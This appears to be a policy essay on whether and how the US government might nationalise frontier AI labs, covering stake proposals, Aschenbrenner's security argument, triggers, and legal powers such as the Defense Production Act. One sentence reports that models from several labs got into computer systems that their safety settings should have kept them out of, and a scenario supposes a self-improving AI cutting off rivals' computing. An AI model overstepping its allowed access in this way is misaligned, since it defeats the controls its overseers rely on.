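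A government's majority stake in a lab would show up in a law, a contract or a securities filing. A takeover of the research would be harder to see, but the likely signs are an order giving officials authority over research plans, a government appointee at the head of the lab, or the transfer of its staff to an agency. A secret arrangement might go unnoticed for a while, though a company with thousands of employees would struggle to hide one for long. The definition doesn't cover how much influence a government has over a lab that stays private, so that needs separate attention.

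### Hard cases

The US government nationalised General Motors in 2009. The carmaker came out of bankruptcy with the Treasury holding about 61% of its shares. The Obama administration had already pushed out the chief executive, but it left the design and sale of cars to the company's managers. Officials presented the rescue as temporary, and the Treasury sold its last shares in 2013. Nationalisation can be brief and reluctant, and the company may even ask for it. A lab that could not pay for the computing power it had ordered might be nationalised the same way, without the government deciding that AI was too dangerous for private firms.

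The US government's 2025 stake in Intel does not count as nationalisation, and a larger stake would count only if it carried a majority of the votes. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Much of the money was grants that Congress had already set aside for chip factories. The purchase made the government Intel's largest shareholder, with an option to buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-making business. That option discourages Intel from giving up control but leaves other decisions to the board. Dolan put the stake's value at about $50 billion by June 2026, and Trump told Fortune magazine that he "should have asked for more".

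The 5% stake in OpenAI that Altman discussed in 2026 would not count either. It was worth nearly $43 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. A public fund would probably have held it, perhaps one like Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Such a stake could even weaken government control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which would give Washington a financial reason to help the labs grow. Kalash worries that a government with shares in a lab would be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it.

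In June 2026, Trump said he saw "something very interesting" in public stakes in AI companies and that his officials would look into them, but he named no percentage and did not ask for voting rights. The talks behind his remarks concerned shares that companies would give up voluntarily, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. Neither the remarks nor a deal on Intel's terms would amount to a takeover.

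**Sanders's 50% fund** is the hardest case to classify. The U.S. Senate's text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require every company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue new shares until the Treasury held exactly half of each class. That would double the number of shares, so an investor with 10% of a lab would end up with 5%. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists supplied by leaders of Congress. The commission would vote the public's shares and take as many board seats as those votes could win. Its directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

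Sanders's plan in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* counts as nationalisation because it would give the state control of the labs. With exactly half the shares, the commission would be just short of a majority, but some private shareholders never vote, so it would win most contested votes. The private owners could pass nothing without its support. Sanders wanted the government to be able both to block harmful decisions and to push for better ones. The plan would not produce a centralised project, because the bill forbids the commission to coordinate companies that compete with each other.

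**A ban on private training beside a state project.** It would count as nationalisation if the government built its own frontier programme and banned private companies from training models above a certain size. The labs would keep their owners, staff and existing products, but only the state could decide what frontier model to build next. A ban without a state project would not count, because nobody would have taken over the research. Nor would a ban limited to one dangerous field, such as the virus research in Cheng and Katzke's third scenario.

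**A private lab that needs government consent for every release** does not count as nationalised, because it still chooses what to train and can use its models for its own research while it waits for permission to sell them. Officials could put pressure on that research by delaying approvals, since a lab that can't sell its newest model has less money for the next one. It would count as nationalisation if officials gave consent only to labs that followed a research programme the officials had drawn up.

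### What became of the stake proposals

Officials began discussing direct stakes in AI developers in early 2025, and Altman pitched the idea of a public stake to Trump that year, according to Mint's *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to citizens. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials considered at least two ways of holding the shares, in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) or in "Trump Accounts", the new investment accounts for children.

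None of OpenAI's rivals publicly agreed to match the 5% stake Altman had proposed. Anthropic was not in talks about giving up equity. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might."

OpenAI meanwhile raised money elsewhere. It approached funds from the United Arab Emirates, which discussed investing as much as $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). In early November it received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) named investment firms and the Emirati group among the investors, but not the US government. A 5% stake would have been worth $62.5 billion at that valuation.

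The administration had already taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. In May 2026 it announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum-computing firms. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) quotes the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett calling the holdings "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Many of these companies wanted federal money or, like U.S. Steel, needed federal approval for a merger. OpenAI could raise billions from private investors, so the government had less to offer it in exchange for shares. By early December 2026 the government owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, though Trump had not ruled out taking a stake.

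Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill's fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expected company dividends to pay for the promised $1,000 or so per person a year, although he acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. The Congressional Research Service noted in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional. The bill had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

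## The arguments that governments will take the labs over

No government has yet nationalised a frontier lab, so anyone who forecasts a takeover has to argue from what AI is likely to become. Most such arguments rest on national security. Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version in 2024. He wrote it as a story about the coming years, but his conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Automated research will yield decisive military capability within a few years.
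2. The government will recognise this in time.
3. Private firms can't guard the weights, and the country can't trust them with the decisions.
4. Nothing short of a takeover will meet the state's needs.
5. The state is able to take over.

The argument requires all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The premises tend to be correlated, however, because a single event, such as the theft of a powerful model, would make several of them more believable. The fifth is largely a legal matter and needs separate treatment.

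### Would automated research decide wars?

Aschenbrenner expected automated AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Whoever had it could put the equivalent of billions of tireless scientists to work on weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he suggested that they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

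Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but by his estimate the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI was improving very quickly. The leading country might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could launch them, for example by tracking its submarines with better sensors.

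The best evidence for this premise so far comes from cyber operations. Mythos is a general-purpose model, yet the National Security Agency reportedly uses it against Chinese networks. The Cairo Review adds that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency to help. This makes the model militarily useful, but disarming a nuclear power would take far more than finding flaws in networks.

The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the time it takes to turn a design into a usable weapon. The coalition's lead was in weapons its forces already had, after years of building, testing and training. Automated scientists could speed up weapon design much more than factory construction or crew training. Aschenbrenner acknowledged such delays, but answered that robots would eventually automate the factories too, and that superhuman hacking might cripple a less advanced military before any new hardware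 was ready. Hacking is the more plausible route by 2030 because it needs only software, although defenders will have capable models as well. His dates also depend on automated AI research continuing to accelerate. If each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last, little of what he described will happen this decade.

However, officials might take over a lab because they believed that a decisive advantage was close, even if they were wrong. President Trump already talks about AI as decisive. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September 2026, according to CoinGape.

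### Would Washington notice in time?

Aschenbrenner, taking the Covid-19 pandemic as his model, expected the government to respond slowly at first and then suddenly. In late February 2020 most American officials were still playing down the danger, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of national income. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course over a longer period. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee, but it gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his experiments. When British scientists concluded in March 1941 that a bomb would work, the committee ignored their report for months. The full programme began that December.

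*Situational Awareness* predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, probably after a frightening demonstration of what AI could do. That was a good guess. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A new frontier model later made the administration reconsider, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting labs to give the government early access to their models, and in late September the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security.

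*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) argues that national security officials will see the importance of AGI before politicians do, because their job is to think about the balance of power. It describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each lab, say the visit is "nothing official", and ask to follow the lab's progress. Such contacts could keep the government informed for years before anyone passed a law.

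But governments may notice too late. Readers debated this in the comments under the essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024). One feared that the first AI impressive enough to alarm a government would also be able to do AI research, and that by then the necessary code and chips would be so widespread that seizing the leading lab would gain the government about a year. Another replied that a government was unlikely to stand aside while an AI rose from human to superhuman ability, and that officials could quietly take control of the project. The first reader agreed that if AI learned to do many ordinary jobs several years before it could do research, officials could use those years to bring the largest stocks of chips under control.

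The AI that worries officials is already helping to build its successor. By August 2026, Anthropic's models rated Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's research. Even so, the events of 2026 support most of this premise. The US government began taking AI seriously about when Aschenbrenner said it would, and it got early access to models and voluntary promises. Trump also rejected calls to slow development. If the labs are still private in 2030, it probably won't be because the government failed to see that AI mattered.

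### Can private labs keep their secrets?

In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worried about the theft of model weights, and even more about the theft of algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make models better. He argued that stealing these methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and that thousands of people at the labs had access to them. He pointed to Google DeepMind's safety framework, which described security levels from 0 to 4. A lab needed level 4 to have any chance of stopping a determined attempt at theft by the most capable states, and DeepMind placed itself at level 0.

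He also consulted a security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme if it made them its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the risk below 10%. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further, saying China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab already. Outsiders can't check this claim, because it concerns secret operations, but few dispute that the labs are exposed. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also says AI companies are far from having security that would withstand a state.

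Some private firms keep valuable secrets. Aschenbrenner gave the example of trading firms, whose staff could ruin their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor but generally don't. He thought that only a few dozen people at a lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, so a lab could vet and monitor them closely. The industry is also working on the harder problem of protecting weights. In a talk called *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that about 40 people from across the industry were trying to make level 5 security, the highest level, available to American labs within three years. The government's own record is mixed. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

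His reply was that the labs lack the incentive and the authority to protect themselves properly. If strict security slows research by 10%, a lab that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals, even though the country would be better off if they all adopted it. And no company can threaten to imprison an employee who leaks. The incentive argument is convincing, but it supports a rule that binds every lab rather than a takeover. The government could also provide clearances, guards and help from intelligence agencies without taking over the research, as it already does for private arms manufacturers.

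### Who should make the decisions?

The other half of the third premise concerns authority. Aschenbrenner compared a private lab that had superintelligence to a company with its own nuclear arsenal. He thought its chief executive might overthrow the government, since AI would by then have replaced most of the employees who could refuse to help. He put little trust in the labs' unusual governance arrangements, which he said had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was presumably thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

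He also doubted that competing companies could slow down when safety required it. Recent remarks by Altman support this doubt. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Altman had told employees about the industry's ideas for developing AI safely. According to Inc. Russia's summary, he complained that there were hardly any workable proposals for a speed limit and said OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals. By then, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all got into computer systems that their safety settings should have kept them out of.

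Handing the decisions to the state would concentrate power even further. Aschenbrenner replied that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, and that no company has comparable restraints. His own point about employees weakens this reply, because if AI can replace staff who might disobey a chief executive, it can also replace soldiers and civil servants who might disobey a president. He saw part of the problem. He noted that even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the leaders of a new one.

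The argument shows that private control is dangerous, but not that state control would be safer. This gap hardly matters for predicting whether governments will take over the labs, because officials would make that decision, and they are likely to trust themselves more than they trust a chief executive. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses began with this difference in trust.

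### Would anything less than a takeover be enough?

Aschenbrenner rejected regulation as too slow. He accepted that careful testing and safety standards might work if AI developed gradually, but he expected a fast research loop to be more like a war, with life-or-death choices every week and poor information. For example, ambiguous safety tests on a new model might be a reason to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports might indicate that China had stolen the current weights and was racing ahead. He thought only a single chain of command could handle such choices. A merged project would also combine the best researchers and all the available chips.

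*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that this was a surprising conclusion for someone who described himself as "a big believer in the American private sector". He treated AI as an exception because of its military importance. He thought the government had to command the research, though not necessarily through public ownership.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his forecasts of investment and capability but rejects the conclusion. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet private companies developed electricity and still supply most of it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. Governments buy these things, often without being the largest customer, and keep secret only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. A foreign power can't build a stealth bomber just because it has a good electricity grid. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since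 the state controls nearly the whole process. If AI is a general input that becomes dangerous only after someone adds secret plans, data and equipment, the armed forces can protect those additions without the government taking over the labs.

One of the essay's readers replied that AI has a bottleneck that electricity lacks. Building the model is the hard part, as enriching uranium is for a bomb, because it takes an enormous cluster of chips. Adapting the finished model to a particular task is cheap. The weights contain the result of all that work and, unlike a power grid, can be stolen. Events since 2024 favour this reply. The essay relied on the observation that models of the time were poor at practical tasks until someone built extra software around them, but Mythos was dangerous enough as a general-purpose model that Anthropic would not release it to the public.

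But a bottleneck gives the government a reason to control access to the weights, and it can do that without running the lab. Cheng and Katzke made the broader version of this point in *Soft Nationalization*, where they called the comparison with the Manhattan Project unrealistic. The Cairo Review describes how control might grow in stages:

- **Visibility.** Labs report on their models and large computing clusters, and officials test the models.
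- **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over risky releases, over who may use a model and over what happens to its weights.
- **Operational integration.** Labs run classified projects and give the government priority on their computing capacity.
- **Takeover.** The government turns to this only if the earlier stages disappoint it or a crisis intervenes.

In June 2026 the US government used export restrictions to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its Fable model, an example of the second stage. The Information reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, later threatened more export controls against labs that did not cooperate with the government. Such measures give officials most of what they want, with few drawbacks for themselves.

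The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. It becomes much stronger if research accelerates as quickly as Aschenbrenner expected, because controls on release don't cover a model that a lab uses only to build the next one. Officials who wanted to decide what a lab trains, and to change that decision every few weeks, would in effect be directing its research.

### Events that could tip the balance

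The Cairo Review names four triggers that could push Washington towards operational integration or a takeover.

The first is a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold in cyber operations, biology, strategic planning or autonomous research. It would matter more if the lab itself admitted that a general release was unsafe. Such a model would strengthen the first premise by showing that the military stakes are real, and the second by getting officials' attention. The government responded to Mythos, an early case, by asking for earlier access and more influence over releases, so crossing a threshold in cyber operations is evidently not enough on its own to bring about a takeover. An AI that could carry out research without people might have a greater effect, because it would also cast doubt on controls that apply only at release.

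Officials might also lose track of what the labs are doing. They might learn of a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or be unable to evaluate it independently. This would bear on the fourth premise, since every milder form of control depends on knowing what there is to control. Learning late would also count against the second premise, because officials would not have noticed in time. Automated research makes this trigger more likely because so much of it relies on unreleased models.

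**Military dependence** would build up gradually. If the armed forces came to rely on frontier models for targeting, logistics or warning of attack, they would demand guaranteed access and the right to override the supplier. If a lab refused, that would strengthen the third premise, that private firms can't be trusted with the decisions. But dependence would also give the armed forces a reason to be cautious about a takeover, because it could drive away the lab's researchers and damage a system the military needed.

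The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, the discovery that a rival was using large computing clusters abroad to evade American controls, or evidence that a rival had integrated frontier models into its military in a threatening way. Such a shock would support both of the first two premises. But it would not by itself show that private labs were the problem, and Congress might respond by giving them more money and chips.

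This list leaves out the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs, which Aschenbrenner thought fairly likely to play a major part in the final decision. Proof of a serious theft would strengthen his argument more than any of the four triggers, because it would show that the weights were worth stealing, that private security had failed and that the existing controls had not prevented the theft.

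### Ownership for the public's benefit

Other people want the state to own the labs for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. One reason is fairness. Senator Bernie Sanders says AI companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations from many generations, so "the foundation of AI is our collective human intelligence" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*).

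In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a wider case for nationalising parts of the industry. They argued that decades of publicly funded research had made today's models possible, and that a few firms controlling systems on which whole economies run would turn their wealth into political power. They also compared AI with nuclear technology, which states control tightly because it can produce either electricity or bombs. Khanna (2026) sets out their reasoning in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing with it.

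Khanna replied that inspectors can guard uranium because it is a physical substance, whereas AI consists of code and know-how that has already spread to millions of computers. He also thought it a mistake to treat AI as one industry, because Baig and Annett's fears apply mainly to the few firms that build frontier models, and hardly at all to chip factories or the thousands of small companies that build applications. Even at the frontier, he expected state ownership to make AI safer but also less capable and slower to develop.

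The fairness argument supports a public claim on the profits, which a tax or non-voting shares could satisfy. The worry about political power is a reason for voting shares, but it is an odd argument for a state takeover, because governments already have more power than any company and owning the most capable AI would add to it.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the public to take AI away from its owners because he considers it a weapon of mass destruction. He relies heavily on statements from within the industry, including an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is above 10%. He also cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would have regulators block a model's release over the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to release models that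 risk less harm than that. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, of whether the people or a handful of rich men hold the final say. Some readers mistook his column for a call to bail out the industry, and he replied that he did not want to copy France, which paid companies large sums when it nationalised them in the 1980s.

Ackerman's argument has the advantage of not depending on a race with China. But he also objects to AI "embedding itself within the Security State", and if the government seized the labs, the security agencies would probably have first claim on the models. He would need a public owner that could keep the technology away from them, which is a larger political project than expropriation. He admits that he wants to make the American left comfortable with expropriation, so his column is better evidence of growing ambition on the left than of a takeover soon.

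### Rescuing a lab that fails

A government might also acquire a lab because nobody else wanted it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) doubted that the two companies could ever make lasting profits. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when a better one appears, so a company has very little time to earn back what it spent on training. Customers are learning to use the models more sparingly. Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind the best, which holds prices down.

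If investors lost patience and the companies began to fail, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take them over and split each in two. The researchers would join a public body similar to the national laboratories, where government-funded scientists work on energy and nuclear weapons, and Congress would oversee them. Local or regional utilities would own the data centres and sell computing power at regulated prices, as many already do with water and electricity. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would have to accept civil service pay. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though on a much smaller scale.

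This argument for nationalisation does not depend on any of the security premises, and it leads to a very different organisation. Aschenbrenner wanted the state to build superintelligence as fast as it safely could, whereas Schneier and Sanders would have it stop pursuing AGI, publish how the models work and limit spending on training to what the public benefit justified.

Investors were still putting money into both companies in November, three months after the article appeared. A crash before 2030 is still possible, but if the government rescued the labs, it would have to pay their enormous bills for computing power. It might prefer to let Google, Microsoft or Amazon buy what was left of them, and the best-paid researchers could move to whichever employers pay most.

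### The free-market case against control

Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also rejects milder arrangements, such as government shareholdings or profit-sharing partnerships, because he thinks they rest on the same mistaken belief as outright ownership, that AI is too important to leave to competition. He says people have made similar demands during every revolution in information technology, citing reasons such as safety, security and jobs.

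His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will succeed. In a market, many firms try different ideas and most of them fail, which reveals what works. A government that co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support and which methods they should pursue, and politics would influence both choices. He also fears for free speech if the state controls systems that people use to find information. He would deal with the problems through broad taxes and ordinary regulation that applies to everyone.

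The argument about discovery is persuasive for products that people buy. It is weaker where the market gives firms the wrong incentive, as with security that protects the whole country but slows down the lab that pays for it. Thierer is also arguing about what the government should do rather than predicting what it will do. His argument matters in practice because people close to the president share his fears, most clearly David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser.

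### Have the labs talked themselves into a takeover?

Several industry figures argued in 2026 that AI companies had brought the threat of nationalisation on themselves. Karp, the Palantir chief executive and the most alarmed of them, said in June that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", and that supporters of the idea had momentum. He blamed executives who attribute job cuts to AI when the real cause is a stronger competitor. He said a company that boasts of replacing two-thirds of its workforce might as well sign up to Senator Sanders's manifesto. Lichtenberg noted that technology firms had already announced more than 142,000 job losses that year, so the public had some reason to be anxious whatever the executives said.

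Sacks agreed about the cause. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that he thought Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had damaged public trust by predicting mass unemployment, and that they were now withdrawing those predictions. Sacks said he could "almost support" the senator's bill as a tax on their stupidity. But he firmly opposed it because he feared that a government with its own AI could spy on Americans, rewrite history and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour.

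By September the two chief executives were asking for a deliberate slowing of frontier development. Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, told them to "go ahead" in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead that they could slow down by agreeing to do so, without a new approval process or an exemption from competition law. If they refused, he would conclude that they had wanted regulation only to keep out competitors. He did not address Google and the Chinese labs, which might catch up during a pause. Still, his post shows that an influential adviser wanted less government involvement even after the labs themselves had told him their technology was dangerous.

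Altman's position has been less clear. In March, while renegotiating OpenAI's own terms with the Pentagon, he promised to defer to the government but called its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). In September he criticised both blind optimism and people who use "doomerism" to gain power or control. He told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework for advanced AI after he testified in 2023, but it never had.

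In October he described three endgames to his staff, none of which was a takeover by Washington. One was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another was a merger of the big labs into a single body, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, that would supply models to its member countries. In the third, which he apparently mentioned for completeness, a single company's self-improving AI would give it enough economic power to cut off everyone else's computing supply. The CERN plan resembles Aschenbrenner's merger, except that no single state would be in command.

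Talk of military danger may matter more than talk of lost jobs. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's essay only pretends to describe the future. It argues that presenting AI as a national contest makes governments more likely to treat it as one, and so helps to create the dangerous race the essay predicts. The critique draws on Nathan Sears, who found that states repeatedly failed to remove threats to all of humanity in the twentieth century because they put national defence first. The Cairo Review makes a similar complaint about lab leaders who compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects that comparison because his company's chips also serve video games, logistics and medical imaging. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Nvidia wants to sell more chips abroad.

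Karp and Sacks are probably right that predictions of mass unemployment helped the proposals for public shareholdings. The effect of warnings about danger is harder to separate from the effect of the danger itself. Officials responded in 2026 to a model that could break into computer networks, and they would have had reason to respond however Anthropic had described it. Silence would not have protected the company for long. If a lab hid a dangerous ability and the government found out later, officials would learn both that they had not known what the technology could do and that a private firm had deceived them. That would give them a stronger reason for a takeover than any speech by a chief executive.

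## What the law lets the US government take, and at what price

Aschenbrenner's forecast also assumed that the state could take over the labs. American law lets the president demand information from a private lab, make it put government work first and restrict foreign access to its models. But no current statute clearly lets him take the company. Congress could pass one, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which in December 2026 would have been about $2 trillion for a single lab.

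### Information and priority

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Baker (2021) points out in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. Later amendments extended it to critical technologies, and Baker concludes that it covers AI.

The mildest power in the Defense Production Act, under Title VII, lets the government survey an industry and, if necessary, subpoena a company's records and enter its facilities. President Biden used this title in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Nobody had challenged the order in court by the time Trump rescinded it, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). The maximum fine for refusing information is only $10,000, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026),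 but a judge can also order a company to comply. This may be the most useful existing power for automated research because it also covers models that a lab never releases, though it would not give officials any say over the research.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put a defence contract ahead of a company's other work. The Defense Department alone places more than 300,000 such orders a year, by Baker's count. An order to a lab would give the government priority access to its capacity, but only for the same product that other customers get. The Act excludes employment contracts, so the president can't use it to make researchers work for the government.

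### Compelled contracts and altered models

Title I also gives the president two broader powers. He can make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Judges have rarely ruled on how far these powers extend, and most of the important cases date from the 1950s.

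In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic over its limits on military use of Claude. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the threat's legality depends on what the government demands. It might demand Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, or demand that Anthropic retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refuses.

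The distinction matters because the DPA may not cover products that a company doesn't already make. Some federal agencies think it covers them, but Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and it didn't. The Commerce Department's own regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The major questions doctrine also supports the narrower reading, because under it judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive branch decides matters of great economic or political importance.

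**Claude without its usage limits** could count as an existing product, since its weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. The president's power to allocate services on his own conditions seems to cover such a change. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the product, and that it offers Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favours the government.

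**A retrained Claude** looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the DPA defines "services" to include developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused because Congress had never granted such a power. The FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the DPA, so the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic. But Anthropic could argue that its training choices are expression, and that the First Amendment stops the government from making it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled that question.

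Model weights raise the same problem. Labs usually sell access to models running on their own or a partner's computers, so an order to hand over a copy would be for something they don't normally supply. A lab that had already installed its model on a classified government network would find this harder to argue.

Under existing law, the government would come closest to nationalising a lab by repeatedly ordering it to retrain its models. If officials allocated most of a lab's chips to themselves and specified the models to train on them, they would be directing its research. The president can control the general civilian supply of a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence. Mark and Scher think advanced chips might qualify but model weights would not, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. They also think the Defense Production Act is a poor basis for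 blocking releases or classifying research, since its purpose is to secure supplies for the government.

Because refusing an order is a crime, a lab that disputed one would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. The government has been more cautious with its ordinary arms suppliers. In June 2026, as the Iran war raised concern about missile stocks, Trump invoked the DPA to set up voluntary agreements with manufacturers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

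### The DPA's short renewals

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and a later extension ran to 30 September 2026. The stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September almost certainly extended it by another ten weeks, to 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, included that date, and the signed law contained other extensions from the same draft, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

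By 3 December Congress had passed neither another stopgap nor the annual defence policy bill (The Rio Times, *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown*, 2026). The White House had suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Another stopgap would probably renew the DPA too. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone concluded in 2025 that they could arguably still place orders under existing ones. A short lapse would therefore do little to protect a lab that already had a priority contract with the Pentagon.

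A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the DPA to September 2031 but limit Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents often declare national emergencies, so this would be a modest restriction.

The bill would also stop the government from using the DPA to acquire 15% or more of a company. The Pentagon used the DPA in July 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, although the relevant section doesn't mention buying shares. In *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Davidson (2026) proposed attaching the reform to the defence policy bill.

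### Export controls and emergency powers

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters to labs with many foreign researchers. Officials can impose export controls quickly and without a new vote in Congress. The administration used them in June 2026 to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its Fable model. The controls can keep a model from customers and some staff, but they don't give the government a copy of it or let the government decide what the lab trains next.

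The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, such as a foreign fund's investment in a lab. It doesn't cover purely domestic business, and it allows confiscation only from foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. The Supreme Court also limited how broadly presidents can interpret the act when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, with compensation to the owners, but it is doubtful that a data centre for training AI would qualify.

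### Secrecy on the nuclear model

Secrecy rules could affect a lab more than export controls, because they would cover the research itself. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons or the material for them is "born secret". This means it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a scientist with no government contract discovers it. A similar law for AI could stop a lab's researchers from publishing or freely sharing an important training method, even though the lab had paid for the work.

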